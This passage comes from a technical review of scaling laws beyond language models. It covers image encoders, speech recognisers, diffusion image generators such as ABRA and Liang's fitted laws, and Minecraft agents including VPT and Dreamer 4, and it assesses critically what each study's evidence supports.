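The ObjectNet result shows that recognition was still improving a good deal, although the two models also differ in design. The ReaL result is harder to explain. The improvement almost disappeared with the corrected labels, whereas it should have grown if wrong labels were the only obstacle. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may have taught ViT-G to reproduce the original annotators' habits, including their mistakes, in which case part of its gain on the original labels did not come from better recognition. The reassessed labels may also be ambiguous themselves. Zhai and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classification was probably close to saturation, which is a reasonable conclusion about the benchmark but not about image recognition in general.

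### Image encoders since 2023

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that other systems can use, and developers now judge encoders on many tasks besides classification. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a model more than five times the size of the largest earlier dense vision transformer and reports that performance was still rising with scale.

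In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled images. They describe ImageNet accuracy as having plateaued in recent years, and their model matched that level but did not exceed it. Its clearest gains were on tasks that depend on fine detail. With its weights frozen, the encoder set records for finding objects (a precision score of 66.1 on the COCO benchmark) and for labelling every pixel (63.0 percent average overlap with the correct regions on ADE20k).

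These gains came from a change in method as well as from scale. In DINOv2, the preceding method, long training made the detailed features worse in models above about 300 million parameters. Siméoni and colleagues had to add a training phase to prevent this before the larger model improved results. They also compressed the large model into one of about 300 million parameters that performs nearly as well on a variety of tasks, so a small model can keep much of the benefit of a large training run. The results are a scaling trend without a fitted law, and the change in method makes it hard to say how much of the gain was due to size. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), which tested DINOv3 on medical images, reported that a definitive answer on scaling laws for visual pre-training had been elusive.

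Researchers now use fitted scaling laws to choose between model designs. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. Its formula for ImageNet error, like Zhai's, has one constant for irreducible error and one for random guessing. Because of these constants, the exponent alone doesn't show which design gains more from compute, so the paper compares the slopes of the two curves at chosen compute budgets. MaMMUT's curve is steeper at those budgets. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) fits laws to language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters to measure the value of a separate image encoder. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, models without one need 2.6 to 3.1 times the compute to match the average score of models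 that have one.

### Speech recognisers in 2025 and 2026

In *OWLS*, the widest recent test in speech, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of audio in 150 languages. Across six English benchmarks, the average word error rate fell from 12.1 to 6.3 percent between 0.25 and 9 billion parameters. Most of that improvement came below 2 billion parameters. Going from 2 to 9 billion reduced the error rate by a relative 11.3 percent, which implies a scaling exponent of about 0.08, compared with about 0.26 between 0.25 and 2 billion.

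Chen and colleagues fitted a power law with no constant term to each language's error on a separate multilingual test, and it explained about 95 percent of the variation across model sizes. The fit is good, but they did not use it to predict the error of an unseen model, and the slowdown in English suggests that the formula would eventually need a constant term to represent a floor on the error. They used identical training settings at every size, which may have worsened some models' results.

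The benefit of larger speech models depended heavily on the test. On the clean recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard English benchmark, the error was 2.3 percent with 1 billion parameters, 1.9 percent with 9 billion and 2.0 percent with 18 billion. On a Korean benchmark, it fell from 17.5 to 15.2 percent between 1 and 18 billion parameters. In the 50 languages with the least training data, each with under 35 hours, it fell from 59 to 45 percent between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

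More audio helps less if it resembles the audio a model has already trained on. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving in Korean, Polish and Dutch between 22,000 and 180,000 hours of total training audio. Adding another 180,000 hours from a different source brought large improvements. In *OLMoASR* (2025), giving a small model 20 times as much distinct audio improved its word error rate by only 2.1 percent on short recordings and 0.6 percent on long ones. That experiment kept the total amount of training the same, so it tested the effect of more varied audio, not longer training. The model may also have been too small to benefit from the variety.

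Speech recognition error still falls steeply with more training data in languages where data is scarce. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), the share of characters wrong in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, fell from 16.97 percent with 1 hour of training audio to 3.31 percent with 50 hours, and to 1.88 percent with the full dataset. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports a power law for decoding attempted speech from electrodes in the brain, with error falling in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as training data grew from 440 to 8,800 trials. The paper extends the line to 100,000 trials, but its formula includes no minimum error, and it warns that the signals change over time as the electrodes drift.

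## Image generation

Image generation, unlike speech recognition, has no single right answer, since many different pictures fit a caption such as "a dog on a beach". Researchers who scale image generators therefore track both the training loss and separate scores for the finished pictures, and the model with the lowest loss does not always get the best scores. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which refine a whole picture at once by removing noise in steps. They do not predict a next token, so they are not trained on the cross-entropy loss that Henighan's group measured.

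### Training on noise

Working on raw pixels takes a lot of compute, so most systems first compress the image with an autoencoder, a separate network that turns images into a small grid of numbers and back. In Peebles and Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2023), a 256×256 image becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers in each cell. Patches of this grid serve as tokens, as in a vision transformer, and patches of 2×2 cells give 256 tokens per image.

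The newer scaling studies use flow matching, a close variant of diffusion. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a compressed picture x₀ and draw a grid ε of random noise of the same size.
2. Draw a random time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε.
3. Give the network x_t, t and the caption, and have it predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which is the direction from the picture to the noise.
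4. Compute the loss, the squared difference between the prediction and v.

To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and takes small steps, often 50, against the velocity the network predicts. It usually also applies guidance, which means the network predicts the velocity with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference. Stronger guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but leaves them less varied than the training data.

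The loss is noisy because it depends on the pictures, times and noise randomly sampled for each training step. In a model with 250 million parameters, *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the improvement in reducible loss over 10,000 steps. Fitting a curve therefore requires heavy averaging or a separate evaluation on a large sample.

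The loss is a squared error in velocity, so unlike cross-entropy it also does not measure the likelihood the model assigns to real data. Weighting the errors at different noise levels in a particular way gives a bound on that likelihood, but developers choose other weights because they produce better pictures. In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) computed the training loss, the validation loss, the bound and the exact likelihood for the same models. All four improved along similar curves as compute grew, so the loss is a reasonable substitute for the likelihood, but its values still cannot be compared with a language model's nats per token.

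Even a perfect diffusion model has a loss above zero. At t = 1 the input is pure noise, so the best guess is the average picture, and the error equals the variance of the pictures. At t = 0 the input is a clean picture, which contains no information about the noise. In between, many pictures could have produced the same noisy input, and the best prediction is an average over them. The irreducible loss of a diffusion model measures this ambiguity, not the entropy of the data. *Chimera* (2026), a study of image and video generators, interprets the constant in its scaling law this way.

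### Scoring the finished pictures

The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes thousands of generated and real pictures through Inception, an image classifier, and records the network's internal features for each. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the features, and g and r for generated and real pictures,

FID = |μ_g − μ_r|² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_gΣ_r)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. The first term grows when generated pictures look different from real ones on average, and the second grows when they vary too little or in the wrong ways. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same features without reducing them to a mean and a covariance.

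Neither score measures how well an image fits its caption. CLIPScore does, by comparing CLIP's outputs for the two, but it measures realism poorly. The best guidance strength for each score changes with model size. Chickering and colleagues found that comparing models at one fixed strength would rank them wrongly, so they tuned the strength separately for each model and score.

### More computation per picture

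Early work by Peebles and Xie found a scaling trend but did not fit a formula to it. They replaced the U-Net, the convolutional network used in earlier diffusion models, with a transformer, and trained 12 versions that combined four model sizes with three patch sizes. One pass over a picture took from 0.3 to 118.6 billion operations, and versions that used more computation had a lower FID after the same number of training steps. Smaller patches also improved FID, and they produce more tokens while leaving the number of parameters almost unchanged, so computation per picture predicted quality better than parameters did. With guidance and much longer training, the largest version reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model that also worked on compressed images.

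A small model can't make up for its size by taking more steps to generate each image. The second-largest model had an FID of 25.9 with 1,000 steps, while the largest had a better FID of 23.7 with 128 steps and about a fifth of the computation.

Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger is not Always Better*, found that smaller models often got better FID scores than larger ones when both used the same small amount of compute per picture. They trained U-Nets of 39 million to 5 billion parameters on about 600 million captioned pictures. At 50 sampling steps, larger models did better, and FID improved from 23.76 with 223 million parameters to 20.98 with 2 billion and 20.14 with 5 billion. But when compute was limited to what a model with 866 million parameters uses in three steps, the best FID came from a model with 83 million, which could take about 23 steps.

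These results are compatible because extra steps help a lot when there are few and hardly at all after about 50. A larger model is better only if users can wait. Mei and colleagues relied on automatic scores and their own inspection, without a human evaluation, and they limit their claims to this family of U-Nets.

### A fitted law and a test at 250 times the compute

Liang and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2024, replaced the trend with a scaling law. They trained transformers of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on 108 million captioned pictures, using six budgets from 10^17 to 6×10^18 FLOPs. IsoFLOP profiles gave these formulas for the compute-optimal model size, number of tokens and loss:

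N = 0.0009 · C^0.568, D = 187 · C^0.432, L = 2.39 · C^−0.0273

A thousandfold increase in compute should go into a model about 51 times larger and 20 times more data.

They then extrapolated to 1.5×10^21 FLOPs, 250 times their largest fitted budget, and trained a model with 958 million parameters at that budget. Its loss closely matched the forecast, which is good evidence for the loss law. The extrapolation was longer than the one by Rosenfeld's group for image classifiers. It doesn't test the predicted split of compute between model size and data, because that would require training models of other sizes at the same budget.

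FID followed a separate power law, proportional to C^−0.234, which again accurately predicted the result of the large run. Over the 250-fold extrapolation, the formulas imply that the loss falls by 14 percent, from about 0.74 to 0.63, while FID falls by 73 percent, from about 91 to 25. A small change in a diffusion model's loss can therefore come with a large change in its pictures. Liang and colleagues computed FID from CLIP features, so these values are not comparable with those of Peebles and Xie. Scores for object counts, colours and positions also followed power laws, as did scores from networks trained to imitate human preferences.

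Because the loss formula has no constant term and the best possible loss is above zero, the formula must fail at some larger scale. Its small exponent describes the total loss, as Kaplan's did for language.

### Two hundred tokens per parameter

Chickering and colleagues at Luma AI made the most thorough study of how to divide compute between model size and training data for image generation. Their ABRA family has six flow-matching transformers of 60 million to 2 billion parameters, and the training runs used roughly 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs. Each model trained on 512×512 images until it had processed about 400 image tokens per parameter, so that the best ratio of tokens to parameters would lie well inside the tested range.

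Chickering and colleagues needed only six runs because they kept the learning rate constant, which let them treat a checkpoint partway through a long run as the end of a shorter one. They tuned the learning rate on small models and transferred it to larger ones with μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings as it grows. They measured loss on 100,000 separate samples, using a running average of each model's weights, which gave much smoother curves than the raw training loss. For each ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted loss as a power law in compute plus a constant, then found the ratio with the lowest loss at each compute budget.

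The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual 20 text tokens per parameter for language models, and it hardly changed with the compute budget C. Model size should grow as C^0.495 and data as C^0.505, almost exactly the equal growth that Hoffmann's group found for language.

At 200 tokens per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters is trained on 4×10^11 image tokens. Each 512×512 picture is 1,024 tokens, so the model processes about 390 million pictures, or nearly four passes over the 100 million in the dataset. A language model of the same size would need 4×10^10 text tokens under the older rule of 20 tokens per parameter. By the approximation C = 6ND, training takes 4.8×10^21 operations for the image model and a tenth of that for the language model.

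The size of an image token is a design choice, so the factor of ten does not mean that pictures are ten times harder to learn than text. Each ABRA token covers 16×16 pixels, and a different autoencoder or patch size would change the number of tokens in the same picture. Chickering and colleagues expect the choice of autoencoder to affect their result.

They excluded the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, as a clear outlier, arguing that scaling laws hold only above some minimum scale. Including it changes the best ratio only from 199 to 186. Leaving out any one of the other models gives 188 to 207, and most alternative fitting methods give 183 to 202. Noise in evaluating the loss adds more uncertainty, with a 68 percent interval of 180 to 270. Unlike Liang's group, they did not predict the result of a larger run and then train it, so the law is untested above 2 billion parameters.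 The larger models also saw their training pictures several times, while most of the smaller ones did not complete a full pass through the data. This may have affected the comparison if models learn less from repeated pictures.

### Training past the optimum

The interval is wide partly because the loss changes little near the optimum. Training a smaller ABRA model on twice the best ratio of tokens to parameters, at the same total compute, raised the loss by less than 0.5 percent. The same deviation raised the loss by about 4 percent for the largest model in one set of language experiments. Too little data was far more harmful than too much, so Chickering and colleagues advise developers to choose a smaller model and more data when in doubt. Mei's results suggest that this advice also suits anyone who pays for each generated image.

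They call overtraining "nearly free", which is somewhat generous. ABRA's total loss falls by only about 9 percent over the whole thousandfold range of compute, so a 0.5 percent increase in loss matters more than it appears to. At the fitted slope, offsetting it would take about 1.4 times the compute. The penalty is still larger for language, where offsetting a 4 percent increase would take about 2.3 times the compute by Kaplan's exponent.

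### Higher resolution

Chickering and colleagues repeated the experiment at four resolutions with their models of 120 to 500 million parameters. They assumed that model size and data grow at the same rate, because they had too few model sizes to estimate the exponents well.

| Picture size | Tokens per picture | Best image tokens per parameter | Pictures per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 256 | 165 | 0.64 |
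| 384×384 | 576 | 202 | 0.35 |
| 512×512 | 1,024 | 235 | 0.23 |
| 768×768 | 2,304 | 247 | 0.11 |

Training on larger pictures takes more tokens per parameter but far fewer pictures, because each picture supplies more tokens. High-resolution training is therefore more likely to be limited by compute than by the number of pictures. Yan's group saw a similar pattern in models that predict pixels one by one. The value of 235 at 512×512 differs from the main experiment's 199 at the same resolution, which shows how much the estimate depends on which models are included in the fit.

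### Why the two studies disagree on the split

Liang's exponent for model size is 0.568 and ABRA's is 0.495, a modest difference within the range they measured. Liang's group counted both text and image tokens, for a total of 377 per picture, 256 of them image tokens. Their large test run works out to about 272 tokens per parameter, or 185 if only image tokens count, which is close to ABRA's 165 at the same resolution. With a thousand times more compute, however, Liang's formula would lower the ratio to about 70 image tokens per parameter, while ABRA's would leave it near 200.

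Differences in how tokens were counted cannot explain the different exponents, because the amount of text per image was constant. Chickering and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger compute budgets and more controlled family of models. Liang's fits use only budgets below 10^19 FLOPs, about where ABRA's begin, and include models far smaller than the one Chickering's group excluded as an outlier.

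How Liang's group measured loss may also have contributed. They smoothed the training loss with a running average, which their own tests show can overstate the loss early in training. At their smallest budget, the largest models trained for only a few hundred steps. Overstating those models' loss would make the best size look too small at low compute, and so make it appear to grow too fast. They also used one learning rate for every size. Noise affects the fit in ABRA's data too, where using the raw training loss gives an exponent of 0.40 with the smallest model included and 0.54 without it. The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference was decisive, but ABRA's procedure is more reliable.

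*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) fits separate scaling laws for text and images within a single model that handles both. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.47 for text but only as C^0.37 for images, so images need ever more data relative to text as models grow. All of these studies find that images need plenty of data, but they disagree on whether the amount needed grows faster than model size.

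### The best split depends on the score

Chickering and colleagues also fitted power laws to the scores for finished images, and each score improved predictably with compute. The best use of a given compute budget differed by score. The table shows the best ratio for five of these scores, averaged across budgets. The last column is calculated from how that ratio changes with compute, C. If the ratio grows as C^p, the best model size grows as C^((1−p)/2).

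| Measure | What it compares | Best image tokens per parameter | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | predicted and true velocity | about 200 | 0.50 |
| FID | generated and real pictures, by Inception features | 182 | 0.44 |
| KID | generated and real pictures, by Inception features | 257 | 0.44 |
| CLIPScore | pictures and captions, by CLIP features | 153 | 0.53 |
| CMMD | generated and real pictures, by CLIP features | 294 | 0.57 |
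| KDD | generated and real pictures, by DINOv2 features | 121 | 0.53 |

The exponents from a single family of models range from 0.44 to 0.57, a wider spread than the gap between ABRA and Liang's study. FID and KID have different best ratios, 182 and 257, even though both use Inception features. A developer who wants the lowest FID should put most of any additional compute into data, while one who wants the lowest CMMD should put most of it into model size. It is not yet known which score best matches what people prefer, and Chickering and colleagues call for more work on this.

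Image generators also learn features that are useful for recognition. To measure these, Chickering and colleagues used linear probing. They trained a linear classifier on a frozen generator's internal activity and tested it on ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy also followed a scaling law. The ratio of tokens to parameters that gave the best accuracy was much lower than the ratio that gave the best loss, but it rose steadily with compute. By extrapolation, a model with about 6 billion parameters, trained with about 5×10^22 FLOPs, would be optimal for both generation and recognition.

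### Estimating the best possible loss

Leaving out ABRA's smallest model barely affects the best ratio, but it greatly changes the loss law. The fitted irreducible loss falls from 0.387 to 0.005, and the exponent for compute falls from 0.037 to 0.014. Both formulas give a loss of about 0.60 at 10^22 FLOPs, and they differ by only 1.5 percent even at a thousand times more compute. But the fit with the smallest model implies that about a third of the loss at 10^22 FLOPs is reducible, while the fit without it implies that nearly all of it is. The data are not enough to determine which is right, so neither exponent can be reliably compared with those for other domains.

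Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, propose calculating the best possible loss directly and fitting a power law to the gap above it. If the network's task is to recover the clean picture x₀ from a noisy version x_t, the lowest possible loss at that noise level is

J* = E|x₀|² − E|E[x₀ | x_t]|²

where E is an average and E[x₀ | x_t] is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. For a finite dataset this is computable without training any network, because each picture's weight depends only on its distance from the noisy one. Comparing every noisy picture with the whole dataset is too slow for large collections. Xu and colleagues therefore use random subsets that always include the true source, and reduce the source's weight to correct the resulting bias.

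The tests used models of 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At one high noise level, subtracting the optimal loss strengthened the correlation between log loss and log compute from 0.82 to 0.94, so the points lay closer to a power law. Over all noise levels together, the correlation for the loss above the optimum was 0.99. Models had room to improve mostly at intermediate noise levels, and a training schedule based on the optimal-loss calculation lowered FID on several datasets.

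Calculating the constant is better than leaving it to a curve fit, but the result is the optimum for the training pictures themselves. A network that reached it would reproduce those pictures instead of creating new ones, so a shrinking gap to this optimum is a sign of progress only while the model is still far from memorising its data.

### An autoregressive comparison

Autoregressive image models, which predict tokens in sequence, avoid this difficulty because they can use cross-entropy. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced one such model, VAR, in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*. VAR starts with a single token for the whole picture and then predicts finer and finer grids, producing all the tokens of a grid at once. They trained 12 models of 18 million to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. The reducible loss averaged over all grids fell as C^−0.16 across six orders of magnitude of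 compute, C. That exponent is within the 0.10 to 0.19 range that Henighan's group found for much smaller pictures. The share of wrongly predicted tokens fell only as C^−0.011, probably because many different tokens could plausibly complete the same picture.

The fit is very close, but Tian and colleagues did not use it to forecast a larger model. They also trained their models for 200 to 350 passes over the same 1.28 million images, so the law describes training on heavily repeated data.

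VAR's FID improved from 3.30 with 310 million parameters to 1.92 with 2 billion, and to 1.73 when a filter discarded the weaker pictures. That last score is slightly better than the 1.78 of real photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Tian and colleagues argue that diffusion transformers scale less well, since versions with 675 million, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 2.27, 2.10 and 2.28. But this is weak evidence about scaling, because these models came from different projects and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little this close to the score of real photographs.

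## OpenAI's video pretraining model in Minecraft

Image generators can learn from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures on the web. The web also has many videos of people playing games, but they show only the screen and not the keys the players pressed, so a model cannot learn to play just by copying them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained one network to infer the missing keypresses, then trained a second, VPT, on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video labelled in this way. They call VPT a foundation model, a term more common for language models, but it predicts keypresses and mouse movements.

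Minecraft starts the player with no equipment in a randomly generated world of blocks. Progress follows a fairly fixed order. The player chops trees for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table, and uses it to make a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Researchers measure an agent's ability by how far it gets in this sequence.

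VPT plays through the same interface as a person. It receives the screen image, shrunk to 128×128 pixels, and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. This interface makes even simple tasks hard to discover by chance. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that pressed the attack button at random half the time would succeed about once in 2^60 attempts.

### Inferring the missing keypresses

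OpenAI first paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements. Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video what the player did in each frame. The task is fairly easy because the network receives frames from both before and after each action. For example, if a block of wood breaks, the player must have been holding down the attack button just before. On contractor play that it had not trained on, the network identified 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly, and its predictions explained 97 percent of the variation in mouse movements.

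An agent playing the game cannot see future frames, so behaviour cloning trains it to predict a human player's next action from past frames alone. This requires inferring what the player intends to do. On the same recordings, behaviour cloning needed about a hundred times as much data as inverse dynamics.

To collect training data, Baker and colleagues searched the web for terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They then used an image classifier to remove segments with logos, players' faces or game modes other than survival, which left about 70,000 hours. In a test with equal compute, a model trained on 2,094 hours of filtered video built about ten times as many crafting tables as one trained on 14,785 hours of unfiltered video.

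The inverse dynamics model then labelled the 70,000 hours of video with actions, and VPT learned to predict these inferred actions by behaviour cloning. Its training loss was cross-entropy, as in language models, but it predicted actions instead of words. Baker and colleagues could therefore have tried to fit a scaling law to the loss.

VPT has 0.5 billion parameters. Its training data was 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, or about 5 billion frames before removing those in which the player did nothing. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs and made 30 passes over the data, so most of the frames VPT processed were repeats. If repeated video loses value as quickly as repeated text does, the later passes taught VPT much less than new video would have.

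### Zero-shot play and fine-tuning

Without additional training, VPT could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It also built crafting tables, but averaged only 0.19 per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it got no further along the sequence.

Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by imitation on two narrower datasets. Training on about 3,000 hours of web video showing the start of new games increased the number of crafting tables 2.5-fold but produced no new skills. Training on about 420 hours of contractors building simple houses increased crafting of all kinds 59-fold, and the model began making wooden and stone tools. Although smaller, the house-building dataset had exact keypress labels and came from the same version of the game that Baker and colleagues used for testing.

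### More video, more crafting

Perhaps the most important hypothesis in the project, according to OpenAI, was that contractor recordings are far more useful for training the inverse dynamics model than for training an agent directly. To test it, Baker and colleagues trained agents on between 1 hour and the full 70,000 hours of data. They evaluated each agent zero-shot and again after fine-tuning on the house-building recordings.

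Agents trained on more video collected more logs, mined more and crafted more. In the zero-shot tests, only agents trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. Among fine-tuned agents, pretraining on the full 70,000 hours raised the rates of making crafting tables and wooden tools by orders of magnitude, and only the agent pretrained on the full dataset made stone tools.

The curve does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the data source and model size also changed. Agents trained on up to 1,000 hours of data learned from contractor play with the true keypresses, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more learned from web video with inferred keypresses. The agent trained on the full dataset was VPT itself, which had 0.5 billion parameters, while the others had 71 million.

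Switching to web video could have made the agents better or worse. Inferred labels contain mistakes, and web video can look different from the game used for testing. Both should make the agents worse. But many of the web videos were guides for beginners, which probably show more early crafting than ordinary play does.

The change in model size confounds the fine-tuned results more than the zero-shot ones. In a separate experiment, a model with 71 million parameters trained on all the web video played better zero-shot than VPT did, so using the larger model probably made the benefit of data look smaller in the zero-shot test. After fine-tuning, larger models did better, so the model's size, as well as the extra video, may have contributed to the stone tools.

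New items appeared suddenly, but the model may have learned gradually, because success at a task with many steps can jump even when each step improves slowly. Making a crafting table, for example, takes a practised human about 970 consecutive actions.

The inverse dynamics model needed far less data than the agents. Baker and colleagues trained versions of it on different amounts of contractor play, had each version label the same early-game videos, and trained a new agent on each set of labels. The agents crafted nothing if the labelling model had trained on less than 10 hours of play, and built crafting tables only if it had trained on 50 hours or more. Training it on more than 100 hours brought little or no further improvement. About $2,000 worth of recordings would therefore have been enough to train the labelling model, while the agents continued to benefit from more web video.

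### Larger models were worse, then better

Baker and colleagues also compared models with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The larger models had lower loss on web video held back from training, as in the other domains. But the smallest model played best zero-shot and even made some wooden tools. The 248-million-parameter model also seemed better at crafting than the largest. The smallest model also had the lowest loss on contractor play, which none of the models had trained on.

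Fine-tuning on the house-building recordings reversed the order. The largest model now had the lowest loss and played best, followed by the middle one and then the smallest.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned too much about how web videos look. The game used for testing looks slightly different, which would hurt those models most. Fine-tuning on recordings from the same game would let them adjust to its appearance and use their better knowledge of how people play. In support of this, a few steps of fine-tuning greatly lowered every model's loss on a separate set of contractor recordings, and the larger models then did best. Baker and colleagues describe the investigation as "not conclusive".

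The largest model also trained for longer, making 30 passes over the data while the other two made 15. The largest model's loss on contractor play began to rise after 7 passes, so longer training may have contributed to its poor zero-shot result. Training length cannot explain why the smallest model beat the middle one, since both made 15 passes.

Loss also predicted play poorly during training. While VPT's loss on contractor play rose, its zero-shot play did not get worse. Zero-shot play stopped improving about a third of the way through training, but further training still improved how the model played after fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues write that the weak connection between loss and performance often slowed their work. A developer who chose a model by its zero-shot play would have picked the smallest one, stopped training early, and ended up with a worse agent after fine-tuning.

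### The diamond pickaxe

VPT is best known for making a diamond pickaxe, which takes a practised human over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. It was the first computer agent reported to do so. The result provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because Baker and colleagues used the model with 248 million parameters to save compute and added reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in the game and receives rewards for useful results.

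OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on web videos of early gameplay. The model then played about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 200,000 hours, and received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. By the end of training, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Humans given the same goal and time limit did so in 57, 15 and 12 percent of games, respectively.

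Pretraining on video was essential. The same reinforcement learning applied to an untrained network earned almost no reward, and the agent never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the pretrained model without the early-game fine-tuning learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but not to smelt the ore. Training also penalised the agent for moving too far from the pretrained model's behaviour. Without this penalty, the agent never got beyond crafting tables, probably because it forgot later skills before it could use them.

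VPT therefore shows a strong scaling trend for data and an ambiguous one for model size. Baker and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, and their experiments were poorly suited to fitting one because the labels changed partway through the data series and there were only three model sizes, trained for different lengths of time. Other researchers have since fitted scaling laws to imitation in games, using more controlled experiments.

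### Dreamer 4: better results from less data

Later work makes it harder to credit VPT's results to the amount of video alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. It used no web video and did not play the real game during training.

Dreamer 4 is built around a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show next, given past frames and the player's actions. Training had three phases:

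1. The world model learned to predict the recorded videos.
2. The network also learned to imitate the contractors' actions and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. The agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which generated the frames that followed from its actions.

Hafner and colleagues tested several agents, each in 1,000 one-hour games. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item.

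| Agent | Crafting table | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned on early-game web video | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning on contractor play | 63.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with a current task given | 93.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 97.2 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 before reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
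| Dreamer 4 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The second row is the most surprising, because Baker and colleagues had found that training an agent directly on contractor play gave poor results, yet here it clearly beat VPT. Hafner's group used a newer method and trained only on the parts of the recordings in which players completed relevant tasks. They also had about 2,500 hours of recordings, compared with at most 1,000 in Baker's direct test.

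The lower rows show the effect of method more clearly because these agents all had the same contractor recordings. Learning to predict video first raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, and practice inside the world model raised it to 29.0 percent. That practice also produced the only diamonds, but in just seven games (0.7 percent).

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI found. VPT trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the difference is closer to 28 times. The table also leaves out the two strongest versions of VPT. One was fine-tuned on house-building and made stone tools. The other was trained by reinforcement learning and found diamonds in almost 20 percent of much shorter games, after about 200,000 hours of play in the real game.

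Dreamer 4 used less data than VPT but a larger model, with 2 billion parameters to VPT's 500 million, and it works from much sharper images. Its results show that a better method can make up for a large shortage of data. Hafner and colleagues did not train it at several sizes, so the results don't show how much the larger model contributed.

### How many hours need labels?

Dreamer 4 also supports Baker's finding that a small amount of labelled play is enough. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model got 85 percent of the benefit of having all of them on one measure of image accuracy and 100 percent on another. With 10 hours, it got 53 and 75 percent on the same measures.

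The labels also helped in regions they did not cover. In another test, the world model was trained on video with action labels from Minecraft's ordinary world and unlabelled video from two other regions with very different scenery. In those two regions, it still got 76 to 80 percent of the benefit of full labels.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) separates planning from control. One model, trained on 3,000 hours of Minecraft video, generates video of what should happen next, and a second turns video into keypresses and mouse movements. The second used only 140 hours of play in the game. *D2E* (2025) extends inverse dynamics beyond Minecraft with a single model that can infer players' actions even in games it wasn't trained on. If that works well enough, developers could label gameplay video from across the web without hiring contractors for each game.

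### Learning from other games

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) tests whether data from outside Minecraft helps an agent play it. The agent starts from a model that handles images and text, and trains on about 500 billion tokens, including roughly 20,000 hours of play from many games. Like VPT, it controls the mouse and keyboard directly. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised its success rate on Minecraft tasks from 42 to 65 percent. Adding general image and text data, and records of agents doing other computer work, raised it to 72 percent.

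This is another scaling trend without a fitted law. Each addition increased both the amount and the variety of training data, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The action format also affected the trend. With less than 10 billion tokens, the direct mouse and keyboard format did worse than a format in which the model points to objects on the screen. But the mouse and keyboard format works in any game, which makes much more data usable.

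*Game-TARS* reports a success rate of only 6 percent for VPT on the tasks that involve moving around and handling objects. The comparison is unfair to VPT because the tasks come with written instructions, which VPT was not designed to follow.

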